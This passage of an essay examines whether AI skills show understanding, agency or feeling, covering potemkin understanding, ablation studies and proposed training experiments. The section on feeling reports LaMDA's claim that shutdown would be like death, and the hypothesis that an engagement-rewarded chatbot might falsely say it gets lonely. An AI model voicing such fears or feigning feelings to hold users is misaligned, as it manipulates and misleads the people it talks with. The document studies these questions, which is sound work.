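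One reply is that a good enough model of the partner's expectations can achieve the same result. When someone books a table, both sides know roughly what comes next. *How could we make a social robot?* mentions Google Duplex, a system that held telephone conversations of this sort naturally enough that the other person might not realise they were talking to a machine.

Conversation is harder when the other person's expectations are wrong. Suppose you arrange lunch with a friend for Tuesday, and she writes back, "Perfect, the day after my exam." You know her exam is on Wednesday, so she must think you are meeting on Thursday. She expects you to answer "See you then!", and a system that only met her expectations would do so. If you want the lunch to happen, you will correct her. Modelling her beliefs lets a system detect the mistake, but doesn't give it a reason to correct her.

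A defender of prediction can answer that people in the records usually correct such mistakes, so a model that predicts them well will correct your friend too. That may be enough in familiar cases. But today's assistants often don't check, and the likely reason concerns agency. A clarifying question makes the current reply less useful but helps a few turns later, so training that rewards one reply at a time does little to encourage such questions.

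Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *CollabLLM*. They simulated how a conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewarded the model for replies that led to better results later. Their models asked more questions and did better on tasks that took several turns. In a trial with 201 people, users were more satisfied and finished about 10 per cent sooner.

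## If a model has the skill, does it have the capacity?

When people ask a clarifying question, they have usually noticed that they don't understand something. The CollabLLM models learned to ask more questions too, but perhaps only because questions tended to earn rewards. The same doubt applies to a model that finds a chess sacrifice or writes a good pun. People often argue from the skill to the capacity like this:

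1. People who have the skill have the capacity.
2. The model has the skill.
3. Therefore the model has the capacity.

A model's skill shows that it has the capacity only if nothing else could produce that skill in a system of that kind. Hofstadter assumed this about chess, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. Scientists can make the same mistake about much narrower abilities. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required them.

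With people, the missing premise is usually safe. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct way to classify examples of a concept, and $F_h$ the set of all the ways that people classify them, right or wrong. A set of questions $K$ is a good exam for people if, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

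$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in K \;\Rightarrow\; f=f^*$$

The exam is also valid for models if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough for every misunderstanding a model might have to lead to a wrong answer on at least one question, but nobody has a list of those misunderstandings.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

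"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example, and they misclassified about 28 per cent of examples. The paper reports the classification figure as 55 per cent because its scale sets random guessing at 100 per cent.

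These results show that a good definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept. They don't show whether people would also answer this way, because no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some questions were also hard, and the researchers needed behavioural scientists to label the examples of psychological biases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The score also counts every wrong answer after a correct definition as a sign of misunderstanding, although some could be slips.

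### Performance and competence

Even a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" may slip and say "I swimmed yesterday". Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to show that someone's performance can fall short of their competence, or underlying ability.

In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect objects to fall. If they drop their toys as if they didn't know this, it may be only because they have poor control of their hands. In another case that Firestone describes, researchers suspected that chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't make the sounds, so they raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar,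 so removing the obstacle didn't reveal an ability as it had with the babies.

A model can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers watch for the first problem and often neglect the second. One form of anthropocentric bias is to assume that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. Hu and Frank, for example, found that models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better. The second test also requires a model to judge grammar, which is a different ability from using it.

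Test conditions may also favour people. In one comparison of how well people and models handled deeply nested sentences, the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A network can also have a good method but perform badly because something else interferes. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock already had its method of rotating around a circle while memorised answers were still hurting its performance on new sums.

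Any failure can be blamed on something other than the capacity being tested, so that explanation needs its own test. Models that could solve puzzles about letter patterns did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles also required counting, which models do badly without tools. If Webb and colleagues are right, a model that can count by running code should solve the scrambled puzzles. If it still fails, difficulty with counting is not enough to explain the failure.

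Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it doesn't work the way people do. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add, as long as the method also works on sums it hasn't memorised. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against a related error, comparing machines with an inflated idea of human ability. For instance, a critic who complains that a model can't explain its chess moves should first check how well strong players explain theirs.

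### Several ways to reach one answer

The rhyme example is odd because we expect a person who can explain a rule to be able to follow it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this expectation is unsafe for language models because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, some expert and some mistaken. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to give one verdict on the last day.

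When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones, carrying and then adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one it used. Its ability to explain addition seems to be largely separate from its ability to add. Similarly, GPT-4o could explain rhyme schemes and recognise a failed rhyme, but didn't use either ability when it wrote the poem.

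A model can succeed for a bad reason. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors mentioned in the reviews, and replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed the classification. A model can also fail despite having a good method. Rai and colleagues found models that balanced brackets incorrectly because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

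The model that learned New York taxi routes may be another such case. Its directions implied streets that don't exist, but Queloz and Beckmann report that they and André Freitas have recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from its internal activity. According to their analysis, which is not yet published, the model goes wrong because it loses track of its position on the map during detours and unusually long journeys. This makes it less plausible that the model had learned only which turns tend to follow which. But a driver with an accurate map who gets lost at every detour doesn't understand the city well.

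Base models may also have abilities that they don't reliably use. Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written working consists of a few kinds of step, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that the base model already had internal activity corresponding to each. They trained a simple program to choose the next kind of step and push the base model's activity towards it, which closed most of the performance gap between the two models. This supports the view that prediction produced the separate abilities and later training mainly taught the model when to use them.

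People can also have one ability without a related one. Many people think they understand a familiar mechanism until someone asks them to explain it, and plenty of good musicians can't explain what they do. Queloz and Beckmann accept this but argue that people's abilities occur together often enough for one to be evidence of another. That is plausible, though they don't measure how much weaker the connection is in models. For now, it is safer to test separately whether a model can write a pun, explain it and repair a spoiled one than to infer one ability from another.

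### A criterion for understanding

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". The model's internal states must correspond to the parts of the subject and how they depend on one another, and its computation must use that correspondence to get reliable results over a stated range of cases. The given case must also activate this circuitry correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. Sound circuitry can consist of several crude methods that are accurate only in combination, like Claude's two methods of addition, and the mechanisms may differ from case to case. By this standard, Othello-GPT's many small rules don't by themselves show that it fails to understand which moves are legal.

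A lookup table of all 12,769 sums on the 113-hour clock would always be right, but it would fail the criterion for understanding addition because it doesn't use the relations between sums. If someone changed the stored answer to 100 plus 20, the answer to 101 plus 20 would stay the same, whereas a fault in the rotating method would affect many sums at once. The table's entries, taken together, still match the structure of addition perfectly, so the table fails only because the criterion requires the computation to use that structure as well as match it.

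By comparison, Feucht and colleagues found a circuit of just 28 neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The circuit represents numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with 20 positions separates them. The same few neurons can therefore handle sums that the model has never seen, so the circuit passes the test easily.

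But a pocket calculator seems to meet this criterion too. Its circuits represent digits and carries, use them correctly and always control the display. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this, because they tie each claim of understanding to a particular task and range of cases, and they mainly want to know when to trust a model's output. We should trust a calculator's sums, but it is odd to say it understands addition when it can't adapt to adding hours on a clock or find the mistake in a child's homework. Their criterion is therefore more useful for identifying reliable parts of understanding than for deciding how many of them a system needs. A circuit that reliably recognised one kind of pun would give a model a small part of what it takes to understand jokes.

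*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes between understanding a concept, a state of affairs and a principle. A model might recognise a bishop under many descriptions and track its position without having learned the general rule for how bishops move. A single answer to whether a model understands chess would leave out these differences.

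### Signs of feeling

People also infer feeling from behaviour. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. LaMDA had written that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". Andrews and Birch discuss this exchange in *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience*. In a passage reprinted by York University's news site YFile (2023), they argue that a report of fear is good evidence of feeling in a person but not in a system that has learned from human writing, because such a system can reproduce the signs that persuade us of feeling without feeling anything. They call this the gaming problem, which can arise without any intention to deceive.

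We can't usually explain an animal's behaviour this way. Jonathan Birch says in Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023) that inferring feelings in other animals is reasonable because their nervous systems resemble ours and they evolved as we did. He also points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that we don't have to worry that a mouse knows everything humans find persuasive. A language model may have learned this, and the LSE (2023) notice of Andrews and Birch's work on sentience explains that appearing to feel could be useful to a system that feels nothing. For example, a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking might learn to tell them that it gets lonely.

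One reply is that this argument only rules out LaMDA's plea as evidence that it felt fear, and doesn't show that it felt none. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is equally weak evidence, because post-training affects what chatbots write about themselves. The argument is also weaker for behaviour that the training data doesn't describe, although it is hard to be sure that trillions of words contain no description of a particular sign of feeling.

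Another reply is that a model might acquire feelings by learning to predict people who have them. The gaming problem doesn't rule this out. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* suggests looking inside models for computations that scientists associate with consciousness in people. A language model that had recreated these without anyone building them in would be a serious candidate for sentience. This resembles the search for a circuit that adds, except that scientists disagree about which computations matter for consciousness. Birch also points out that we don't know whether consciousness requires a biological nervous system. If it does, the right computations wouldn't be enough.

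Birch also worries about users who mistake a chatbot for a conscious companion. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to his later work, argues that people could keep the impression of a continuing conversation partner without concluding that it is conscious. Developers could help by having models step out of character or by encouraging users to think of the models as playing roles. But the reply also points out that the impression could harm even users who never thought the model was conscious.

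The gaming problem is much less serious for understanding and agency than for consciousness, as long as the tests include new cases. Understanding and agency, as used here, are about what a system can work out and do. A model that imitated a chess player well enough to find good moves in unfamiliar positions, and changed its plans when they failed, would have much of both. Consciousness is about whether a system has any experience, and a model that imitated someone in pain equally well might feel nothing.

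A mouse can presumably suffer without understanding any game, so the ability to feel doesn't seem to require this kind of understanding. Whether a being has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, is a further question. Many philosophers tie moral status to the ability to feel, and some think certain kinds of agency would be enough without feeling. On the first view, a model's grandmaster rating is no reason to worry about its welfare. On the second, its skill might matter, but only if the model also had goals of its own, which winning at chess doesn't require.

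## How could a dependence be tested?

To find out whether a skill depends on a capacity, researchers need to compare how well systems that differ in the capacity perform the skill. They also need to measure the capacity and the skill separately. If "understands chess" just means "wins at chess", no experiment could show that winning doesn't require understanding.

### What a dependence claim predicts

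Call the skill S and the capacity C. S might be accompanying a singer, for example, and C might be hearing her. The claim that S depends on C suggests up to three predictions:

1. No system has S without C.
2. Removing C from a system removes S.
3. Improving C improves S, even if predictive competence stays the same.

A single counterexample refutes the first prediction. The second prediction is a better test of claims about using a skill than of claims about learning it, because a system might need the capacity only while it learns. To test a claim about learning, researchers have to remove the capacity before training starts.

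The third prediction doesn't strictly follow from dependence. A pianist needs fingers, for example, but wouldn't play better with an eleventh. The prediction is reasonable only if the system has less of the capacity than it could use. The test also has to hold predictive competence constant, because models tend to get better at most things as they get larger and train more. Their hearing and their accompaniment might therefore improve together even if neither depended on the other.

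### Leaving the capacity out

One way to look for a counterexample is to build a minimal model, designed without the capacity, and test whether it has the skill. Tang's KinGPT learned only from chess positions and their best moves, yet it solved most of the checkmate puzzles it was tested on. Solving such puzzles therefore doesn't require being able to discuss chess. It might still require some understanding of the board, because KinGPT could have developed that during training, just as Othello-GPT developed a representation of its board without being given one.

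Researchers can rule out perception more easily than understanding. A model that receives no sound can't hear a singer, whatever else it learns. To rule out understanding, they need a program simple enough to inspect completely, such as a lookup table. IDyOM, which predicts melodies by counting, is nearly as easy to inspect. If IDyOM could write tunes as well as a good songwriter, writing tunes that good wouldn't require anything it lacks.

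A minimal model's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may just be too small or have too little data. The version of KinGPT that learned from ordinary games probably failed for lack of data. To support the claim that a skill depends on a capacity, researchers would have to add the capacity to the same model and show that it helps more than an equally large addition of another kind. Removing Leela's network from Queen was a partial test of this sort, but it also removed a lot of computation.

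### Removing the capacity from a trained model

Researchers can also disable part of a trained network, which is called ablation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model picks the funnier of two punchlines 80 per cent of the time. Researchers disable the parts that track what the characters in a joke believe, and its accuracy falls to 60 per cent. That could be because any damage makes the model worse. They therefore need a matched control, in which they disable equally large and equally active parts that don't track beliefs. If accuracy then falls to 76 per cent, the loss specific to tracking beliefs is

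$$(80-60)-(80-76)=16\text{ points}$$

Researchers should also test the model on puns that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. If its accuracy on those falls just as much, the ablation has probably damaged something more general. The same reasoning applies to a stroke patient who can explain stories but not jokes.

If accuracy stays at 80 per cent, picking punchlines may still depend on tracking beliefs, because a network can have several mechanisms that do the same job. Queloz and Beckmann describe how the small language model GPT-2 continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain components copy "Mary" into the prediction. When researchers suppress one of them, backup components later in the network take over, which McGrath and colleagues call the hydra effect.

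Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections already found. They found several sets with little overlap. Even when the sets shared a few connections, the model could still do the task without any one of those connections.

If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce a skill, the skill survives when one is disabled and is lost only when both are. With ten possible mechanisms, there are 1,023 combinations to disable. So when a skill survives an ablation, this shows only that the skill doesn't depend on the disabled part. To conclude that the skill doesn't depend on the capacity, researchers also have to show that the ablation removed the capacity. In the punchline experiment, they could check that the model now fails simple questions about what the characters believe.

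Queloz and Beckmann warn against a related mistake, which they call the localisation fallacy. Researchers commit it when they find a reliable circuit for a task, notice that it is inactive in some cases, and conclude that the model has no reliable method in those cases, even though it may be using another one.

### Changing what the model represents

An intervention can provide better evidence than an ablation because it lets researchers predict a particular new answer instead of just a worse one. In an experiment that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of preeclampsia, it suggested decreased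 appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce another sensible suggestion.

A similar experiment could test whether a model uses an audience's beliefs to write jokes. Researchers could change the model's representation of what the audience knows and predict which punchline it will switch to. If it switches as predicted, the model uses that representation to write jokes. Another model might still write jokes without such a representation, so the result would not support the general prediction that no system has the skill without the capacity.

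Strong interventions can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Chawla and colleagues altered the internal board in their Othello networks at all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. They also leave open how much other parts of the network compensate. When they steered a network from one set of rules to another, they also made a matched control change, which didn't have the same effect.

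Researchers also need to check that the network itself computed the information. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already reflect gender and which capital belongs to which country. A probe that finds these relations in a language model may therefore have found something that was easy to read from the data.

### Removing the skill from the training data

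A model that writes puns may have learned how sounds and meanings are related, or it may be recombining puns from its training data. Researchers could tell which by training a new model on the same data with every pun removed. If the new model could write good puns after a short explanation of what a pun is, its skill would have to come from something more general. If it couldn't, the original model had probably relied on examples, although the new one might only be unfamiliar with the form.

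Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did something similar on a smaller scale. They took about 528 million chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to the engine Stockfish, and removed about 2.5 million that could arise only after a pawn had turned into another piece, such as positions with three white queens. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the rest and tested it on several kinds of position absent from its training data.

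| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one kind than a player starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than the choice of moves did. The model's 23 per cent agreement with Stockfish in Chess960 is still well above chance, because a player has about 20 legal first moves and random choice would match about 5 per cent of the time. Several first moves are also about equally good, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be no worse. In puzzles, where usually only one move is right, the model agreed with Stockfish 68 per cent of the time in the removed kinds of position and 71 per cent in ordinary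 ones. But the 2 per cent result is no better than guessing among 50 moves.

Mészáros and colleagues removed only certain kinds of chess position from the training data, so their model could learn how a queen moves from boards with one queen and then apply this to boards with three. The result is good evidence that what the model learned about the rules transfers to new combinations of pieces, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn chess without chess examples.

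Examples of a skill like humour would be much harder to remove from the training text. Puns turn up in headlines, shop names and ordinary conversation, and a model might learn a lot from the few that a filter missed. A strict filter would also remove a great deal of text about what people believe and how they talk, which the model might need for other reasons. Researchers would therefore need to train a second model for comparison, with the same amount of pun-free text removed.

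### Altering the task

The easiest design is to change a familiar task and see whether a model can still do it. Zangari and Marcuzzo did this with spoiled puns. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks so that the general method stayed the same but the right answers changed. One task was to say whether a four-move chess opening was legal, and in the altered version the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Another was to give the finger positions for guitar chords, on a normally tuned guitar or a retuned one. A third was to name a particular note in a famous melody, in its usual key or a different one.

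These are the results for GPT-4, as it was in March 2023, when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Legality of chess openings | 88% | 54% |
| Guitar chords, one string retuned to a common alternative | 43% | 26% |
| Guitar chords, two strings retuned | 43% | 10% |
| Notes of famous melodies | 64% | 45% |

Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions to check whether the models had understood the change. GPT-4 always located the swapped knights and bishops correctly, but its accuracy in judging the openings was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It had understood the instruction but couldn't apply it over several moves.

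GPT-4 could judge fairly well whether ordinary openings were legal, but it had little understanding of why they were legal, if understanding has to carry over to altered cases. That counts against the claim that this narrow skill requires understanding, but not against a similar claim about playing a whole game well.

The altered version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to understanding. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that even the variant's starting positions differ in how hard the decisions are. The test can also understate a dependence, because the altered version may have appeared in the model's training data. One of the altered guitar tunings is popular in metal music, and GPT-4 did better with it than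 with the others.

A poor score may also understate what the model can do. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base nine, it was right 39 per cent of the time. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88 per cent, compared with almost 100 per cent in base ten.

Later models do better, but they still have trouble with altered tasks. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models answered questions about tables in which some familiar facts had been changed. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up one entry, but lost 10 points on more complex questions and 19 on the hardest. Reward training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a reward-trained model with 7 billion parameters fell from 75 to 41 per cent when problems contradicted familiar rules.

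*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates two kinds of question about what would have happened. If a program adds a hidden number to its input, anyone who is given that number can work out what the program prints for an input of 6. Someone who knows only that the program printed 12 for an input of 5 must first infer that the hidden number is 7, which makes the question harder. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on coding questions of the first kind but got fewer than half of the second kind right. So the difficulty of an altered task can depend on how much the model has to infer before it can apply the change. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other recent models are still far from perfect on open-ended what-if questions, though these may be difficult for anyone.

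In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on chess positions at three levels of familiarity. 500 positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 arose after ten random moves by each side, and 500 had pieces on random squares. The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. In the random positions, models that did little or no reasoning chose moves about as good as random legal ones. Reasoning improved their play, but each extra token helped relatively less in unfamiliar positions.

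The models also made many more illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their most robust evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the same rules can be harder to follow in some positions than in others. In their random positions, the player could start in check, which makes most moves illegal. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do when they reason at length. They cite early scores on ARC-AGI-3 as further evidence of limits, but newer models have since done far better.

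### Matching two training runs

The most direct test of a learning claim is to train two models that differ only in whether they had a chance to acquire the capacity. Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a similar comparison with kittens in 1963. They connected pairs of kittens so that one walked around a striped drum while the other rode in a basket and saw almost the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked judged depth normally. Acting seemed to matter, though the passive kittens may also have paid less attention.

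Chawla and colleagues come fairly close to this kind of matching in models. They trained networks of the same design on the same number of games, but with different rules. However, their networks differed in what they had to learn, not in whether they could perceive or act.

To test the role of hearing, researchers could train one model on recordings and another on the scores of the same pieces. Matching the models on predictive loss would be hard, because the one trained on recordings also has to predict details such as a violin's tone and background noise, so the same loss would mean different things for each. Researchers could instead match them on a shared task, such as predicting the next note of new melodies, and compare how well they compose. If the model trained on recordings composed better, that would support the third prediction, but that model would also have received information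 about timing and tone that the scores leave out.

### Two accompanists

It is easier to match models that differ only in whether they could act during training. Suppose researchers train two accompanist models of the same design to predict the same recorded duets. One, the studio model, then trains on more recorded duets. The other, the stage model, spends the same number of training steps playing with partners who respond to it, and gets rewards when its chords fit.

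The stage model also has to keep training on recorded duets, or it would get worse at predicting them. The researchers can adjust its mix of live playing and recordings until both models have a loss of 1.8 bits per chord on new duets. This is better than making the losses equal by stopping the studio model's training early, which would put that model at a disadvantage.

Forty singers then test both models without knowing which is which. Each model first accompanies a recording of each singer, which stays the same whatever the model plays. Later it accompanies the singer live, so she can hear the chords and respond. The score is the percentage of beats on which the melody note belongs to the chord.

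| Model | Recorded partner | Live partner |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | 58% | 46% |
| Stage | 62% | 60% |

The stage model is 4 points better with recorded partners and 14 points better with live ones. The interaction effect is the difference between these two advantages:

$$I=(60-46)-(62-58)=10\text{ points}$$

Subtracting the 4 points removes any advantage the stage model has regardless of partner. Without the recorded condition, the researchers might have attributed all 14 points to the model's ability to play with someone who responds.

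The researchers can estimate the uncertainty by calculating the interaction separately for each singer. If the 40 values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{40}\approx3.2$, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of singers.

But the interaction could still be due to luck in training these two networks, so the researchers should train several pairs. If five pairs gave interactions of 14, 6, 11, 9 and 10 points, that would be convincing evidence that live training was the cause. Interactions of 35, −10, 20, −5 and 10 also average 10 points, but they would be much weaker evidence. The researchers also need to check that scores with recorded partners aren't close to the maximum, which could hide a larger advantage for the stage model with those partners.

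A reliable interaction would show that models that predict recorded duets equally well can differ in how well they play with a live partner, and that live training causes some of the difference. Predictive loss would then be an inadequate measure of the skill. The result wouldn't show that an accompanist must have agency, because another way of training might work as well.

It also wouldn't show which part of live training helped. Besides acting, the stage model received examples of wrong chords and of singers responding to them. To separate these effects, the researchers could train a third model by prediction on transcripts of the stage model's sessions. Suppose its loss on new recorded duets is also 1.8 bits, and it scores 61 per cent with recorded partners and 56 per cent with live ones. Compared with the studio model, its interaction is $(56-46)-(61-58)=7$ points. So 7 of the 10 points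 would come from having examples of live playing, and 3 from taking part.

Even those 3 points might come from the model's practice at recovering from its own mistakes rather than from agency. To test agency more directly, the researchers could give the models the goal of slowing a singer down. Some singers would respond to late chords and others to long ones. A model that switched from late chords to long ones when the singer didn't slow down would be choosing its actions for their effects.

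If the studio model had also scored 60 per cent with live partners, it would be a counterexample to the claim that learning to accompany at that level requires live feedback. But the singers might have done most of the adapting, so experimenters should tell some of them not to adjust to the model. If both models had scored 30 per cent, we could learn very little from the interaction, since neither model would have much of the skill.

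### Who can run these experiments?

Anyone with access to a model can alter the task they give it, and many researchers have. Minimal models are affordable enough for one person to train, as Tang did with KinGPT, and a graduate student could train a chord predictor of similar size. Ablation and intervention require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can use them on open models but usually not on the strongest commercial ones.

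University groups can afford matched runs and data removal if the subject is a board game or chords. Nobody seems to have run the accompanist experiment in this form. The comparisons of ReaLchords with its prediction-only version come closest, but they didn't hold predictive loss equal. Most of the live training would need simulated partners, since people couldn't play enough sessions, and the stage model might learn to exploit quirks of the simulation. The final test would still need human singers.

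For general conversation or humour, only a large developer could remove all examples of the skill from trillions of words and train one strong model on what was left and another on a matched control set. Smaller models cost less to train, but if one trained without jokes couldn't write them, it might be too weak to learn how any other way.
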